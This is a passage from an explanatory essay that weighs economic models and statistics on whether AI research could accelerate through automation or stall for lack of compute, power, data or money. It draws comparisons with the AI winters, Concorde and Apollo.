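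Ord combines the floor and the ceiling into a sequence that he finds plausible. Human research first produces ordinary exponential growth. AI then shortens the time each generation takes, so growth accelerates until that time cannot get any shorter. After that, AI capability grows exponentially at machine speed and finally levels off. Whether a singularity in Vinge's sense occurs depends heavily on the height of this plateau. An explosion that ended at a low ceiling could transform the software industry and then stall without producing minds that people cannot understand.

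Progress could also become hard to manage without continuing to accelerate. If AI made research ten times faster and the speed-up then stayed constant, each year would bring as much progress as a decade would have without it.

### The compute bottleneck

Jones's equation, as applied above, has research labour as its only input. But AI research also needs experiments, and a fixed stock of chips can run only so many of them. A million AI researchers may have to wait for the same computers to test their ideas.

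Economists describe such mixtures with a constant-elasticity production function. With equal weights on the two inputs, it is:

R = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

R is effective research effort, K is the compute available for experiments, and L is labour. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily labour and compute can replace each other. When σ is above 1, they are substitutes, so enough labour can make up for a shortage of compute. When it is below 1, they are complements, and at zero they are useful only in fixed proportions, such as one rider per bicycle.

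Let K, L and R all start at 1, then hold K fixed while labour grows without limit. If σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so L^ρ shrinks towards zero. Research effort approaches a ceiling of 2^(σ/(1−σ)):

| Elasticity of substitution σ | Most that unlimited labour can do to research effort |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | Doubles it |
| 0.7 | Raises it 5-fold |
| 0.8 | Raises it 16-fold |
| 0.9 | Raises it 512-fold |
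| 1 or more | No ceiling |

With σ at 0.5, ten times as much labour gives 1.8 times the effort, and no amount of extra labour can raise that above 2 times. The ceiling also depends on the weight given to compute. With σ at 0.8, giving compute three-quarters of the weight lowers the ceiling from 16-fold to about 3-fold, while giving it one-quarter raises the ceiling to 256-fold. To work out the maximum speed-up, we would therefore need to know how scarce compute is today as well as the value of σ.

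Once research effort is near its ceiling, additional AI researchers add little, and progress runs down as it would with a fixed human staff. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) derive the conditions for an explosion with a fixed stock of hardware. If σ is above 1, an explosion requires only that λ exceed β, as before. If σ is below 1, it requires β to be negative, which means that ideas get easier to find as technology advances. In that case, a constant human staff could have set off an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

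They estimated σ from the choices of four AI companies (OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek) between 2014 and 2024. As compute became much cheaper relative to wages, the companies used far more of it per employee. Their first model gives σ = 2.58, so labour and compute are strong substitutes. The second assumes that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest current models. Those experiments became more expensive, even relative to wages, because the models grew so fast. The second estimate is −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, so extra researchers would add nothing without extra experiments.

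The evidence behind both numbers is thin. It consists of only 27 observations, each for one company in one year, and the headcounts mix researchers with other staff. Whitfill and Wu lacked yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always one-third of training compute. They acknowledge that this assumption in effect holds the number of large experiments constant and could make the second estimate badly wrong. The first estimate is also fragile, because one check that prices compute differently lowers it to 0.89, below the threshold. With equal weights, however, 0.89 would still allow a rise of more than 300-fold before the bottleneck stopped it.

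*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), whose co-authors include Whitfill and Wu, calls these findings inconclusive. The two models differ in whether they assume that small experiments can predict what will work in a large system.

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note by Davidson, appeared before Whitfill and Wu's estimates. It answers an older argument, which borrows its elasticities from other parts of the economy. One study of US manufacturing put σ at 0.7, for example. Davidson gives several reasons why such numbers may mislead:

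- *Range.* The studies typically cover cases in which the ratio of labour to capital varied by about a factor of two, while an explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude.
- *Quality.* They measure the effect of more workers, but AI researchers could also become smarter and think faster.
- *Time to adapt.* Over longer periods, firms find new methods that suit their inputs, and the measured elasticity rises towards 1. AI researchers might reorganise their work in days or weeks.
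- *Cheaper experiments.* More efficient algorithms let a laboratory run more experiments of a given capability on the same chips.

A sceptic can reply to the last point that only experiments near the frontier count, and that better algorithms do not increase their number. Davidson answers that the world can run fewer of these experiments than it could a decade ago, because the largest training runs have grown faster than the total supply of AI chips. Yet algorithmic progress did not slow down. This is good evidence against an elasticity near zero, since extra staff could not have compensated for the missing experiments if research needed both in fixed proportions. It is much weaker evidence against an elasticity of 0.7 or 0.8, because AI companies were hiring rapidly in the same years.

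Davidson's best guess for σ is between about 0.83 and 1, which would allow at least a 32-fold speed-up. He bases this partly on his judgement, informed by conversations with AI researchers, that a limit on the speed-up below tenfold is implausible. He tentatively gives a 10 to 40 per cent chance that software alone could raise effective training compute by five orders of magnitude in less than a year. On this view, an explosion would probably get under way before the bottleneck stopped it.

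### Tasks that resist automation

Research labour can itself contain bottlenecks. If coding takes 90 days of a 100-day project and human judgement takes the other ten, even instant coding makes the project only ten times faster. As automated work gets cheaper, the remaining human tasks account for more of the cost and limit how fast the research can go. Economists call this the Baumol effect. Tadepalli explains that this effect is why the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones emphasised full automation as the condition for explosive economic growth.

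Tadepalli applies their task model to AI research and rejects an assumption hidden in L = C × A. If labour is just a quantity, then enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Similarly, enough copies of a weak AI system could replace a strong one. Tadepalli therefore separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, the output per unit of compute on those tasks. With compute and human staff fixed, an explosion now has two conditions:

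λη/β > 1 and λμ/((1 − σ)β) > 1

In the first, the efficiency condition, η (eta) is the percentage by which efficiency rises when A rises by 1 per cent, so if η is 1, this is the familiar returns ratio. In the second, the capability condition, μ (mu) is the percentage by which the share of tasks that only humans can do shrinks when A rises by 1 per cent. Here σ is now the elasticity of substitution between research tasks, and it is below 1.

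In the model, progress accelerates only if efficiency and capability both improve fast enough. If only efficiency does, the tasks that still need humans limit the overall pace. If only capability does, the same compute has to cover more tasks, and the number of AI researchers it can support grows too slowly. Progress can accelerate without full automation, as long as the human share of tasks keeps shrinking fast enough, even if it never reaches zero.

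Tadepalli estimates the capability condition from the growth of METR's time horizon and the spread of task lengths in METR's tests. Under his assumptions, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60 per cent of the remaining human work. At his baseline values, the capability ratio is 3.45 and the efficiency ratio is 1.07. The efficiency ratio is close to 1 because the efficiency of AI software has grown about 2.5-fold a year, while research staff has grown about 2.4-fold. He draws 200,000 combinations of values from the ranges in the evidence, and both conditions hold in 49 per cent of them. Tadepalli warns that this is not the probability of an explosion, because the result depends on the ranges he chose.

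His more robust finding is that efficiency was the lower of the two ratios in 80 per cent of the draws. Efficiency is also the most uncertain input, and estimates of its annual progress range from about 9 per cent to more than threefold. The capability estimate is weaker than its high value suggests, because it assumes that only length makes a task hard for AI. A person may need only an hour to choose a promising research direction, but that choice could be automated later than a week-long programming task. The model also leaves out the compute needed for experiments, so it cannot be used to answer the objection that Whitfill and Wu examined.

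### Thorstad's critique and a reply

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that sustained acceleration is an extraordinary claim and that its supporters have not supplied the strong evidence it needs. He also sees good reasons to expect the opposite, because ideas get harder to find, one slow step can hold up a whole process, and physical resources are limited. He adds that huge increases in computing power have brought much smaller, roughly linear gains at tasks such as chess.

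The models already include most of these obstacles. Harder ideas correspond to β, slow steps to σ, and physical limits to a ceiling on A. An obstacle prevents an explosion only if it is strong enough. Physical limits rule out infinite growth, but they may leave room for many orders of magnitude of progress.

The argument from chess depends on the choice of scale. Ord notes that Elo ratings, the usual measure of chess strength, are logarithms of a more basic quantity that gives the odds of one player beating another. Steady gains in Elo are therefore exponential gains in the odds. Neither scale is obviously right for intelligence, so the same chess record could support either side.

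Thorstad's point about the burden of proof still holds despite this reply, because published estimates of the returns ratio fall on both sides of 1 and nobody has shown that self-improvement would accelerate. But those estimates don't justify confidence that it would run down, either.

### Whether the feedback is strong enough now

Cunningham and colleagues calculate whether AI progress could currently accelerate by itself, without any growth in compute or human staff. They follow an improvement once round the loop and multiply three effects:

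1. *From research effort to software efficiency.* Both have roughly tripled every year, so they set this return at 1.
2. *From efficiency to capability.* On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), each 1 per cent gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points, so a tripling adds about seven.
3. *From capability back to research effort.* This is the unknown.

Suppose efficiency rises by 10 per cent, which adds about 0.65 ECI points. For the loop to sustain itself, that gain must raise research productivity by about 10 per cent, or about 15 per cent per ECI point. If each point raises productivity by more than this, progress accelerates, and if by less, the effect fades with each round.

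For a rough comparison, Cunningham and colleagues use Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, and the later Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 ECI points higher. AI's benefit to engineers was not clearly above zero at the start of that period. More recently, Anthropic staff reported in a survey that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point, well below 15 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, so the true return would be even lower.

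They acknowledge that this average may hide a recent rise. If the return per point rose linearly from zero and produced a fourfold gain overall, it would now be about 17 per cent, just above the threshold. If the true gain was only twofold, the return would now be about 9 per cent. The calculation is decent evidence that the loop was too weak on average over the period, but it does not rule out that the loop has since become strong enough.

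Passing the threshold might still bring only what Cunningham and colleagues call a "growth spurt". Suppose an AI system depends on two processes that each use half of the compute, and AI researchers can improve only one of them. Even if they reduce that process's compute use to zero, overall efficiency only doubles. Some components are also near a natural limit. For example, a program that already uses 50 per cent of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient. AI researchers are likely to do best where results are easy to check, so a spurt could greatly improve mathematics and coding while broader abilities lag.

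Progress in software may also depend on growth in hardware. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that many past improvements in algorithms help mainly at large scale. In an extreme version of this, capability equals training compute multiplied by the smaller of two numbers, compute and algorithmic efficiency. If compute stops growing, capability stops growing too once efficiency catches up with compute, however good later algorithms are. But researchers may have looked for algorithms that suit large systems because they expected to have ever more compute. If so, they might find different ones if compute stopped growing.

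In practice, compute is unlikely to stay fixed. More capable AI brings in revenue, which pays for more chips, data and experiments that improve AI further. This economic loop could sustain a slower acceleration even if the software loop alone would fade. It could also weaken if revenue is lower than expected or if investment in AI outgrows what the economy can fund.

### What the models can settle

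In these models, whether self-improvement accelerates or runs down depends mainly on the returns ratio when labour is the only scarce input. If experiments or human judgement are essential, it also depends on how far AI labour can replace them. The shortest possible generation time and the height of any ceiling determine how fast an acceleration could become and how long it could last.

The values in these models have to be measured, and AI companies hold much of the necessary data. Cunningham and colleagues found no public figures for the share of research spending used to run AI systems as researchers. They suggest that companies publish this share, along with the growth of their algorithmic efficiency and the proportion of technical advances that AI produces. Tadepalli calculates that knowing the exact rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty in his model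 about whether an explosion occurs, more than all the other inputs together.

Ord points out that whether growth becomes singular depends on its entire future course, so even better data from a limited period could not prove or rule out a singularity without strong assumptions about the shape of the curve. For example, if growth rates were 10, 20 and then 30 per cent in successive months and kept rising by 10 percentage points a month, the growing quantity would outpace any exponential but remain finite on every date, although the first few months would look like the start of a singularity.

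## Statistics on research effort, computing power, energy and money

Economists find that in most industries, keeping a technology improving at a steady rate takes more and more research. In AI, the amount needed seems to be rising much faster. AI progress could therefore slow because the remaining ideas are harder to find, or because companies cannot keep adding researchers, chips, electricity, data and money.

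### Research productivity and Moore's law

The best-known measurements come from Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* They treat growth as the number of researchers multiplied by the productivity of each one. Official counts of researchers are a poor guide, because firms also spend research money on equipment and materials. Bloom and colleagues therefore start from budgets. A set of slides on their method, *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find*, explains the intuition as asking how many researchers a given budget could hire. The calculation has three steps:

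1. Choose a measure of progress, such as crop yields or the density of transistors on a chip, and find its yearly growth rate.
2. Divide the industry's research spending by the wage of a skilled worker to get the effective number of researchers.
3. Divide the growth rate by this number to get research productivity.

Suppose an industry spends $10 billion a year on research and skilled workers earn $100,000 a year. Dividing the spending by the wage gives 100,000 effective researchers. If the industry's technology improves by 5 per cent a year, and ten years later it takes 200,000 effective researchers to achieve the same rate, research productivity has halved.

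Moore's law is the clearest case of falling research productivity because the growth rate has hardly changed. Chip density has risen by about 35 per cent a year for 50 years, according to Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find*, while the effective number of researchers rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. Research productivity, the growth rate divided by the effective number of researchers, therefore fell to one-eighteenth of its 1971 level, halving roughly every ten years.

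These figures can also support the case for an intelligence explosion, although they seem to be strong evidence against one. Research effort grew by about 7 per cent a year and chip density grew about five times as fast, which implies a returns ratio of about 5. In the standard model, progress accelerates when this ratio is above 1. If each doubling of chip density had also doubled the supply of researchers, chip progress would have sped up. Sustaining Moore's law took ever more people because better chips did not supply researchers, but AI might change that.

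The US economy as a whole gives a much lower ratio. Bloom and colleagues calculate that research effort has to double every 13 years to keep income per person growing at a constant rate. Income per person grows by about 2 per cent a year, so the ratio is below 0.4. An AI forecast based on this literature depends largely on whether the forecaster assumes that AI research is more like chip design or more like the whole economy.

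Matt Clancy, who reviewed the debate for the OECD in an essay also called *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, sees considerable consensus among economists that, measured in a particular way, constant research effort does not produce constant growth. The measure matters a good deal because it uses percentage growth. If a crop yield starts at 100 units and a fixed research staff adds ten units every year, growth is 10 per cent in the first year and 9.1 per cent in the second. Research productivity falls by this measure, although the staff achieve as much as before.

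The cause is more disputed. EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* contrasts the Bloom findings with work by the economist Teresa Fort and colleagues, who followed US firms over four decades. They found that researchers had become more productive at generating patents, and that firms' output had weakened for reasons unrelated to patenting. This evidence suggests that the problem arises between having an idea and bringing it to market. However, patents are an imperfect count of ideas, because companies can also file more of them for legal reasons. Firms have also kept raising their research budgets, which would be odd if research had simply become a bad investment. They may be doing so because the world market has grown, so an idea that costs more to find can also sell to more people.

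### Slower growth and fewer people

In *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), the economist Robert Gordon describes a slowdown across the whole US economy. He finds that total factor productivity, the part of growth that extra labour and capital cannot explain, rose by about 1.9 per cent a year from 1920 to 1970 and at about a third of that rate from 1970 to 2014. He argues that electricity, the internal combustion engine and modern sanitation changed daily life in ways that can happen only once.

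Later work by Gordon and Kenneth Ryu covers US manufacturing, where productivity growth fell from 3.3 per cent a year in 1987–2010 to −0.3 per cent in 2010–2023. At the old rate, productivity would have risen by about 52 per cent over those 13 years, but it fell by about 4 per cent. Gordon and Ryu attribute the change partly to diminishing returns to innovation, but also to a surge of imports from China, Mexico and other lower-wage economies, which hurt the profits, investment and innovation of US factories.

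The main difficulty with using productivity statistics in this debate is that trade, weak demand and idle factories all lower measured productivity, whatever is happening in the laboratories. AI developers were more than quadrupling their training compute every year in the same period, and factory statistics did not reflect it. Measured national productivity can therefore be low even while AI is progressing very fast.

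*Where I have landed on "ideas getting harder to find"*, a short post on the Progress Forum, accepts that ideas get harder to find but adds that people also get better at finding them. Growth depends on the balance between the two, and it has accelerated over the long run, which would make the last fifty years an aberration. This is a fair objection to projecting Gordon's slowdown forward for centuries. It is less reassuring about the next few decades, because past acceleration relied on a growing population, and population growth is ending in many countries.

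Charles Jones worked out the consequences in *The End of Economic Growth?* (2022). If the number of researchers is constant, his standard model predicts that technology keeps improving for ever, but ever more slowly. If the number shrinks at a steady rate, technology approaches a fixed ceiling, even without a disaster or ban. Suppose that ideas get harder to find about as fast as in the US economy (β = 3), that researchers do not duplicate one another's work (λ = 1), and that technology starts out improving by 1 per cent a year. If the number of researchers then falls by 1 per cent a year, technology will only ever improve by another 59 per cent. Most of that improvement comes in the first century, by the end of which growth has slowed to about 0.13 per cent a year.

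The main objection is that researchers need not be human, and even a modest contribution from AI could offset a decline of 1 per cent a year. Countries could also train a larger share of their people as researchers. *Something is getting harder to find but it's not ideas* disputes the premise that exploring ideas inherently becomes harder as they accumulate. If bad institutions cause the decline in research productivity, better ones might reverse it. Jones's ceiling is best read as a warning about a world in which AI has already stalled, because the number of human researchers would still matter most there.

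### Are ideas in AI getting harder to find?

Luis Garicano and Alex Imas published the post *Are we approaching an intelligence explosion?* in November 2026. According to Noah Smith's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026), their data show that AI progress has accelerated but that each unit of progress has cost more than the last. They also estimate an economic model of recursive self-improvement and conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an explosion less likely.

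Both observations can be true. If spending triples while the yearly gain in capability rises by half, progress has sped up, but each unit of it costs twice as much. Companies pay for larger training runs as well as for researchers, so the cost of progress could rise even if each researcher were as inventive as ever.

Their conclusion is plausible but does not settle whether progress would accelerate, because the returns ratio can exceed 1 even when ideas get harder to find. Forethought's estimate of algorithmic progress suggests that the ratio is above 1, while Cunningham and colleagues set it at 1. Ramez Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, calculates that the feedback loop would need to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. METR, by contrast, guesses that AI caused about 80 per cent of a recent acceleration at Anthropic, but the data are not public.

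Research effort has grown much faster in AI than in chipmaking. By Tadepalli's figures, efficiency rises 2.5-fold and research staff 2.4-fold each year, which means that research productivity, measured by the method of Bloom and colleagues, falls by more than half every year. Chip firms took 43 years to increase their effort 18-fold, while AI companies growing at 2.4-fold a year need just over three. At that rate, a staff of 5,000 would exceed 30 million people after ten years.

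Such hiring has to end soon, and if AI does not take over the work, progress will slow sharply but not stop. In the labour-only version of the standard model, with λ at 0.75 and β set to match Tadepalli's figures, efficiency would still rise nearly eightfold over the next five years if staff numbers were frozen, compared with almost a hundredfold if hiring continued at the old rate.

Published papers offer more indirect evidence. In *Are New Ideas in AI Getting Harder to Find?* (2024), Charlie Harrison looked for a rising "burden of knowledge", meaning that researchers must learn more before they can contribute anything new. He found that the average number of citations and co-authors on papers increased between 1983 and 2023, as it has in mathematics and economics. Both are weak proxies, because search engines make it easier to cite more papers, and large experiments need larger teams even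 when the ideas behind them are simple.

Researchers may also be looking in too few places. In a preprint described in Popular AI's *Study of 7.2 million papers* (2026), Beichen Lu and colleagues examined about 7.2 million computer-science papers from 1990 to 2025. Their results suggest that a major breakthrough draws attention to the winning approach and so reduces the variety of ideas available for the next breakthrough. Popular AI rightly warns that this is not evidence of a technical ceiling. But if Lu and colleagues are right, ideas seem hard to find partly because researchers crowd into the same area, and a setback for language models might help by sending them elsewhere.

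### Epoch AI's limits for 2030

In August 2024, Epoch AI published *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, a study of whether developers could keep quadrupling the compute of their largest training runs every year. On that trend, the largest run of 2030 would use about 2 × 10²⁹ operations, some 10,000 times as many as GPT-4. Epoch AI concluded that this was probably feasible, and estimated how large a run each input would allow by 2030:

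| Input | Largest feasible run, in operations | When the trend would reach the low estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ | Late 2028 |
| Chips | 1 × 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ | Around the end of 2029 |
| Training data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² | 2029 |
| Speed of communication between chips | 3 × 10³⁰ to 1 × 10³² | 2032 |

The dates in the last column are based on the trend reaching 2 × 10²⁹ in the middle of 2030. Compute quadruples each year on this trend, so a tenfold error in a limit, in either direction, moves its date by only 20 months. Even with an error that large, the trend should still reach a limit around 2030.

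### Chips and memory

Epoch AI considered advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory more likely than silicon wafers to limit the supply of chips. Advanced packaging joins processors and memory into one unit, and high-bandwidth memory feeds data to the processor fast enough to keep it busy. Epoch AI estimated that a single training run in 2030 could use the equivalent of 20 million to 400 million of Nvidia's H100 chips. The range is wide because it is uncertain how fast factories can expand and how much of their output one developer could buy.

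Chip components are already scarce in 2026. Shortages in this industry tend to last, because new factories take years to build and manufacturers do not want to be left with empty ones if demand falls. Developers would still have all their existing compute during a shortage, but they would have to choose between using it for training, experiments and paying customers. A war that destroyed the main factories belongs instead with the causes of collapse.

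### Electricity

The 2026 edition of the AI Index, an annual survey from Stanford University, puts the total power capacity of AI data centres at 29.6 gigawatts. Qazinform's *AI is advancing faster than expected* compares this to the peak demand of New York State. Epoch AI had calculated that the largest training run of 2030 would need about 6 gigawatts, a fifth of the AI Index total. That run would use 5,000 times as much compute as Llama 3.1, a large Meta model of 2024, but only about 200 times as much power, because chips would become more efficient and training would take longer.

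A 200-fold rise over six years means multiplying power by about 2.4 every year. If all AI data centres grew at that rate from 29.6 gigawatts, they would need about 420 gigawatts after three years, close to the average output of all power stations in the United States. Total capacity cannot plausibly grow that fast for long. A single developer could sustain that rate for longer by taking a larger share of the total, but its competitors would have to grow more slowly.

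Local opposition may limit data centre construction before physical supply does. *Stanford's 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* (Ana Maria Constantin, 2026) reports that US voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures in early November 2026. Developers can build elsewhere, including abroad, so the votes will delay some projects and move others. They would limit the national total only if most places with spare power voted the same way.

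### Training data

Developers still have unused text, but their needs are growing quickly. Epoch AI estimates the total stock of public human text at hundreds of trillions of tokens. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion in 2024, and later models have used 30 trillion or more. A common rule for efficient training is that data should grow with the square root of compute, so if compute quadruples every year, the need for data doubles. At that rate, a developer that used 30 trillion tokens this year would need 240 trillion in three years, and doubling the stock of public text would delay a shortage by only one year.

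Epoch AI based its range for data on web text and other media such as images and video. AI-generated data could raise the limit further, but Epoch AI considered this possibility speculative and treated it separately. The usefulness of such data depends on the subject. In mathematics and programming, a computer can check the answers, so a system can practise on its own attempts almost without limit. The blogger Dwarkesh Patel, whom Noah Smith quotes, says that AI has overtaken the best humans within a few years wherever such practice is possible, and expects the same to happen in AI research. Computers cannot check business strategies or short stories as reliably, so a shortage of human examples would matter more there.

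Developers have also changed how they use compute. Bengio and colleagues report that improvements increasingly come from post-training, which refines a model after its first long training phase, and from letting the model produce intermediate steps before it answers. Neither requires a new body of text the size of the internet. They also found that larger initial training runs still improve capabilities, so a lack of text had not stopped progress by early 2026. But they consider it plausible that a shortage of data or energy could slow progress or cause it to plateau before 2030.

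### The AI100 panel on scaling and money

The One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), based at Stanford, asks a panel of experts to assess the field every five years. Michael Wooldridge of Oxford chaired the 12-person panel that reported in November 2026. According to Constantin's summary, the panel believes that scaling, or using ever more compute and data, drove the main advances of the past five years. New, high-quality data is now in short supply, however, and compute for the leading models costs too much. The panel expects developers to turn to smarter algorithms, smaller models and more time for reasoning.

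The AI100 panel expects a change in how inputs are used, which is less of a stall than the headline that scaling is "running out of road" suggests. According to the panel's takeaways, which Lucy Smith (2026) lists in *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*, the frontier is shifting towards reasoning and towards the compute that models use when they answer questions. The panel also expects the next five years to surprise people as much as the last five did if the current pace continues. More reasoning time still requires chips and electricity, so it relieves the shortage of text more than the shortage of power.

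The panel finds that investment in data centres and chips has surpassed earlier booms, and that Nvidia alone produced more than 15 per cent of US stock market gains in 2025. Yet, as Constantin reports, the panel sees no sign of AI's benefits in national economic statistics or in what companies earn from their investments, and it concludes that AI "is not yet paying its way".

Private AI investment in the United States reached $285.9 billion in 2025, according to The Decoder's *Stanford's AI Index 2026 shows rapid progress, growing safety concerns* (2026). Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* estimates that by early 2026 generative AI was worth $172 billion a year to US consumers beyond what they paid for it, up from $112 billion a year earlier. Most of these tools are free or nearly free, so much of the value goes to people who don't pay, while the companies' revenue, although growing at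 a historically fast rate, has to cover record spending on compute.

In *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?*, the economist Robin Hanson writes that AI companies' revenue has levelled off far below what their spending requires, and mentions fears of a crash followed by big cuts in AI development. He gives no figures for the plateau, which would be a sharp break with the growth that Stanford HAI found earlier in the year. Even if he is wrong about the plateau, a crash is possible, because revenue can grow quickly and still disappoint investors who paid for even faster growth. *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026) mentions a large market drop in November 2026, but one fall in share prices is weak evidence of what companies will spend over the following years.

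Even without a crash, the cost of scaling rises quickly. Training compute has been growing about fourfold a year, while the compute that a dollar buys has improved by about 30 per cent a year. If developers closed this gap only by spending more on runs of the same length, the cost of the largest run would triple every year. A run that cost $1 billion today would cost about $90 billion in four years and $276 billion in five, nearly as much as all US private AI investment in 2025. Longer training runs and cheaper methods of calculation can delay these increases, but only a very large rise in revenue could pay for them indefinitely.

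### From a fall in investment to slower research

Consider a company whose yearly purchases of compute have quadrupled for many years, because it triples its spending and chips keep getting cheaper. Assume that none of its chips wear out. If improvement depends on the logarithm of compute, as past scaling suggests, a change in spending would have these effects in the next year:

| Spending on new chips | Growth in total compute | Progress from extra compute, compared with before |
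|---|---|---|
| Keeps tripling | 300 per cent | The same |
| Stays level | 98 per cent | About half |
| Falls by 80 per cent | 20 per cent | About an eighth |
| Stops | None | None |

Investors could slow AI down just by keeping their spending level. The effect grows in later years, and total compute rises by 64 per cent in the second year if spending stays level. But even the deep cut in the third row leaves some growth, and the company can still find better algorithms with the chips it has.

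A company under financial pressure would probably protect the services that earn revenue and give its researchers less compute. With fewer experiments, algorithmic progress would slow, and layoffs would slow it further. Some of the loss would be temporary, because a crash also makes chips and staff cheaper for the companies that survive. AI research continued after earlier funding collapses, though those involved far smaller sums.

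A shortage stops progress completely only if the missing input is essential and people can neither replace it nor use it more efficiently. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, models AI's potential contribution to a field as depending on the share of research tasks it performs, how well it performs them, and how strong the remaining bottlenecks are. A shortage of text might thus barely affect progress in programming but delay some other fields for years. Chips, electricity and money are harder to do without, but researchers would still have this year's supply if growth were limited.

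A slowdown could turn into a stall if investors react to it. Weaker progress would lower expected revenue, investors would then pay for less compute, and progress would weaken again. Spending would stop falling at the level existing customers can support, and research might continue there at a modest pace. That level depends on revenue, so the AI100 panel's remark about AI not covering its costs matters more for the chance of a stall than its remarks about data.

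Outsiders could see such a slowdown earlier if companies published the right figures. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI has disclosed how its models' pretraining perplexity, a measure of how badly they predict text, has improved over time, and that OpenAI has called on other companies to do the same. If companies also disclosed the compute and staff behind each improvement, economists could calculate research productivity for AI as Bloom and colleagues did for chips.

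## Case histories of technologies that stalled or were stopped

Governments and investors have twice withdrawn funding from AI, in the 1970s and in the years after 1987, in what researchers call AI winters. These periods provide evidence of how an advanced technology stalls, how long a stall lasts and what restarts progress. Supersonic airliners, Moon landings and several deliberate moratoria offer further evidence.

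### Two AI winters

The first AI winter followed years of confident promises. In 1966 a US government committee found that machine translation was slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translation, and the agencies that had spent about $20 million on it largely stopped funding it. In Britain, the Science Research Council asked the applied mathematician James Lighthill for an outside opinion on AI. His *Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey* (1973) concluded that no part of the field had produced the major impact that researchers had promised.

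Lighthill put much of the blame on what he called the combinatorial explosion. If a program has ten options at each step, a five-step problem has 100,000 possible sequences to search, and a ten-step problem has ten billion. Methods that handled toy problems could therefore fail completely on real ones. After his report, only a few British universities kept substantial AI groups. In the United States, Congress had pressed the Defense Department to fund only research with a clear military use. In 1974 the department's research agency, DARPA, ended a speech-recognition grant to Carnegie Mellon University of about $3 million a year.

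Funding returned around 1980 because of expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists in a narrow field. One of them configured orders for the manufacturer Digital Equipment Corporation and saved it tens of millions of dollars a year. Fear of Japanese competition also helped. After Japan announced a national programme to build intelligent computers, Britain and DARPA responded by 1983 with large programmes of their own. British public funding had recovered about ten years after Lighthill's report.

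Many buyers of expert systems ran them on Lisp machines, expensive computers designed around Lisp, then the main programming language of AI. By 1987 ordinary workstations could run the same programs well enough for much less money, and the Lisp machine industry, worth about half a billion dollars, quickly collapsed. The problems with expert systems themselves emerged more slowly. Engineers had to write every rule by hand, and each new rule could interact badly with thousands of others. Large systems became expensive to maintain and failed on cases nobody had anticipated. DARPA's new managers cut AI spending in the late 1980s. This AI winter has no agreed end date, since commercial interest began to recover in the 1990s but heavy investment in neural networks started only after 2012.

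Funding stalled in both AI winters, but capabilities kept improving. A team at Bell Labs trained a neural network to read handwritten digits in 1989, and IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997. Researchers could continue because universities and corporate laboratories could afford the computers they needed, which got cheaper every year regardless of AI funding. A similar loss of funding would slow research more today, because no university can pay for a frontier training run. Researchers would still have the existing models, though, and could keep studying smaller ones.

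### Concorde and Apollo

Hobbs and colleagues chose the speed of passenger aircraft as the historical parallel for their stall scenario. Concorde entered service in 1976, flew at twice the speed of sound and crossed the Atlantic in about three and a half hours. Airlines had taken options on more than 70 in the 1960s, but only 14 carried paying passengers, all for the British and French national airlines, which had little choice but to fly them. The last commercial flight was in 2003.

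Supersonic passenger flight is possible but expensive, because drag rises steeply near the speed of sound. Concorde burned several times as much fuel per passenger as a Boeing 747, and the 1973 oil shock made that fuel much more expensive. That same year, the United States banned civil supersonic flight over land because of the sonic boom, which removed some of the most profitable routes. In 2025, President Trump ordered regulators to repeal the ban, and several companies are working on quieter or cheaper designs, but no airline has brought supersonic travel back.

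Crewed lunar flight stopped more abruptly. Twelve people walked on the Moon between July 1969 and December 1972, and nobody has done so in the 54 years since. NASA received over 4 per cent of the US federal budget in 1966 and about 1 per cent by the mid-1970s. It decided to end production of the Saturn V rocket in 1968, before the first landing. Apollo's only customer was the US government, which mainly wanted to beat the Soviet Union. After the first landing achieved that, further landings were expensive and added little to what the government wanted from the programme.

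NASA's effort to return to the Moon shows why stalls can outlast their causes. Suppliers closed their production lines and engineers retired, so NASA had to develop a new rocket for its Artemis programme instead of ordering more Saturn Vs. AI would lose less in a stall of the same length, because anyone who holds a trained model can copy the file almost for free, and chip factories would keep running for their other customers.

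AI as a whole also differs from Apollo in having hundreds of millions of users. The largest training runs are more like Apollo. OpenAI dropped the expensive GPT-4.5 much as airlines rejected Concorde. Air travel kept getting cheaper and safer for decades after its speed levelled off, and AI could likewise spread and get cheaper even if the most capable systems stopped improving.

### Who enforced the earlier moratoria

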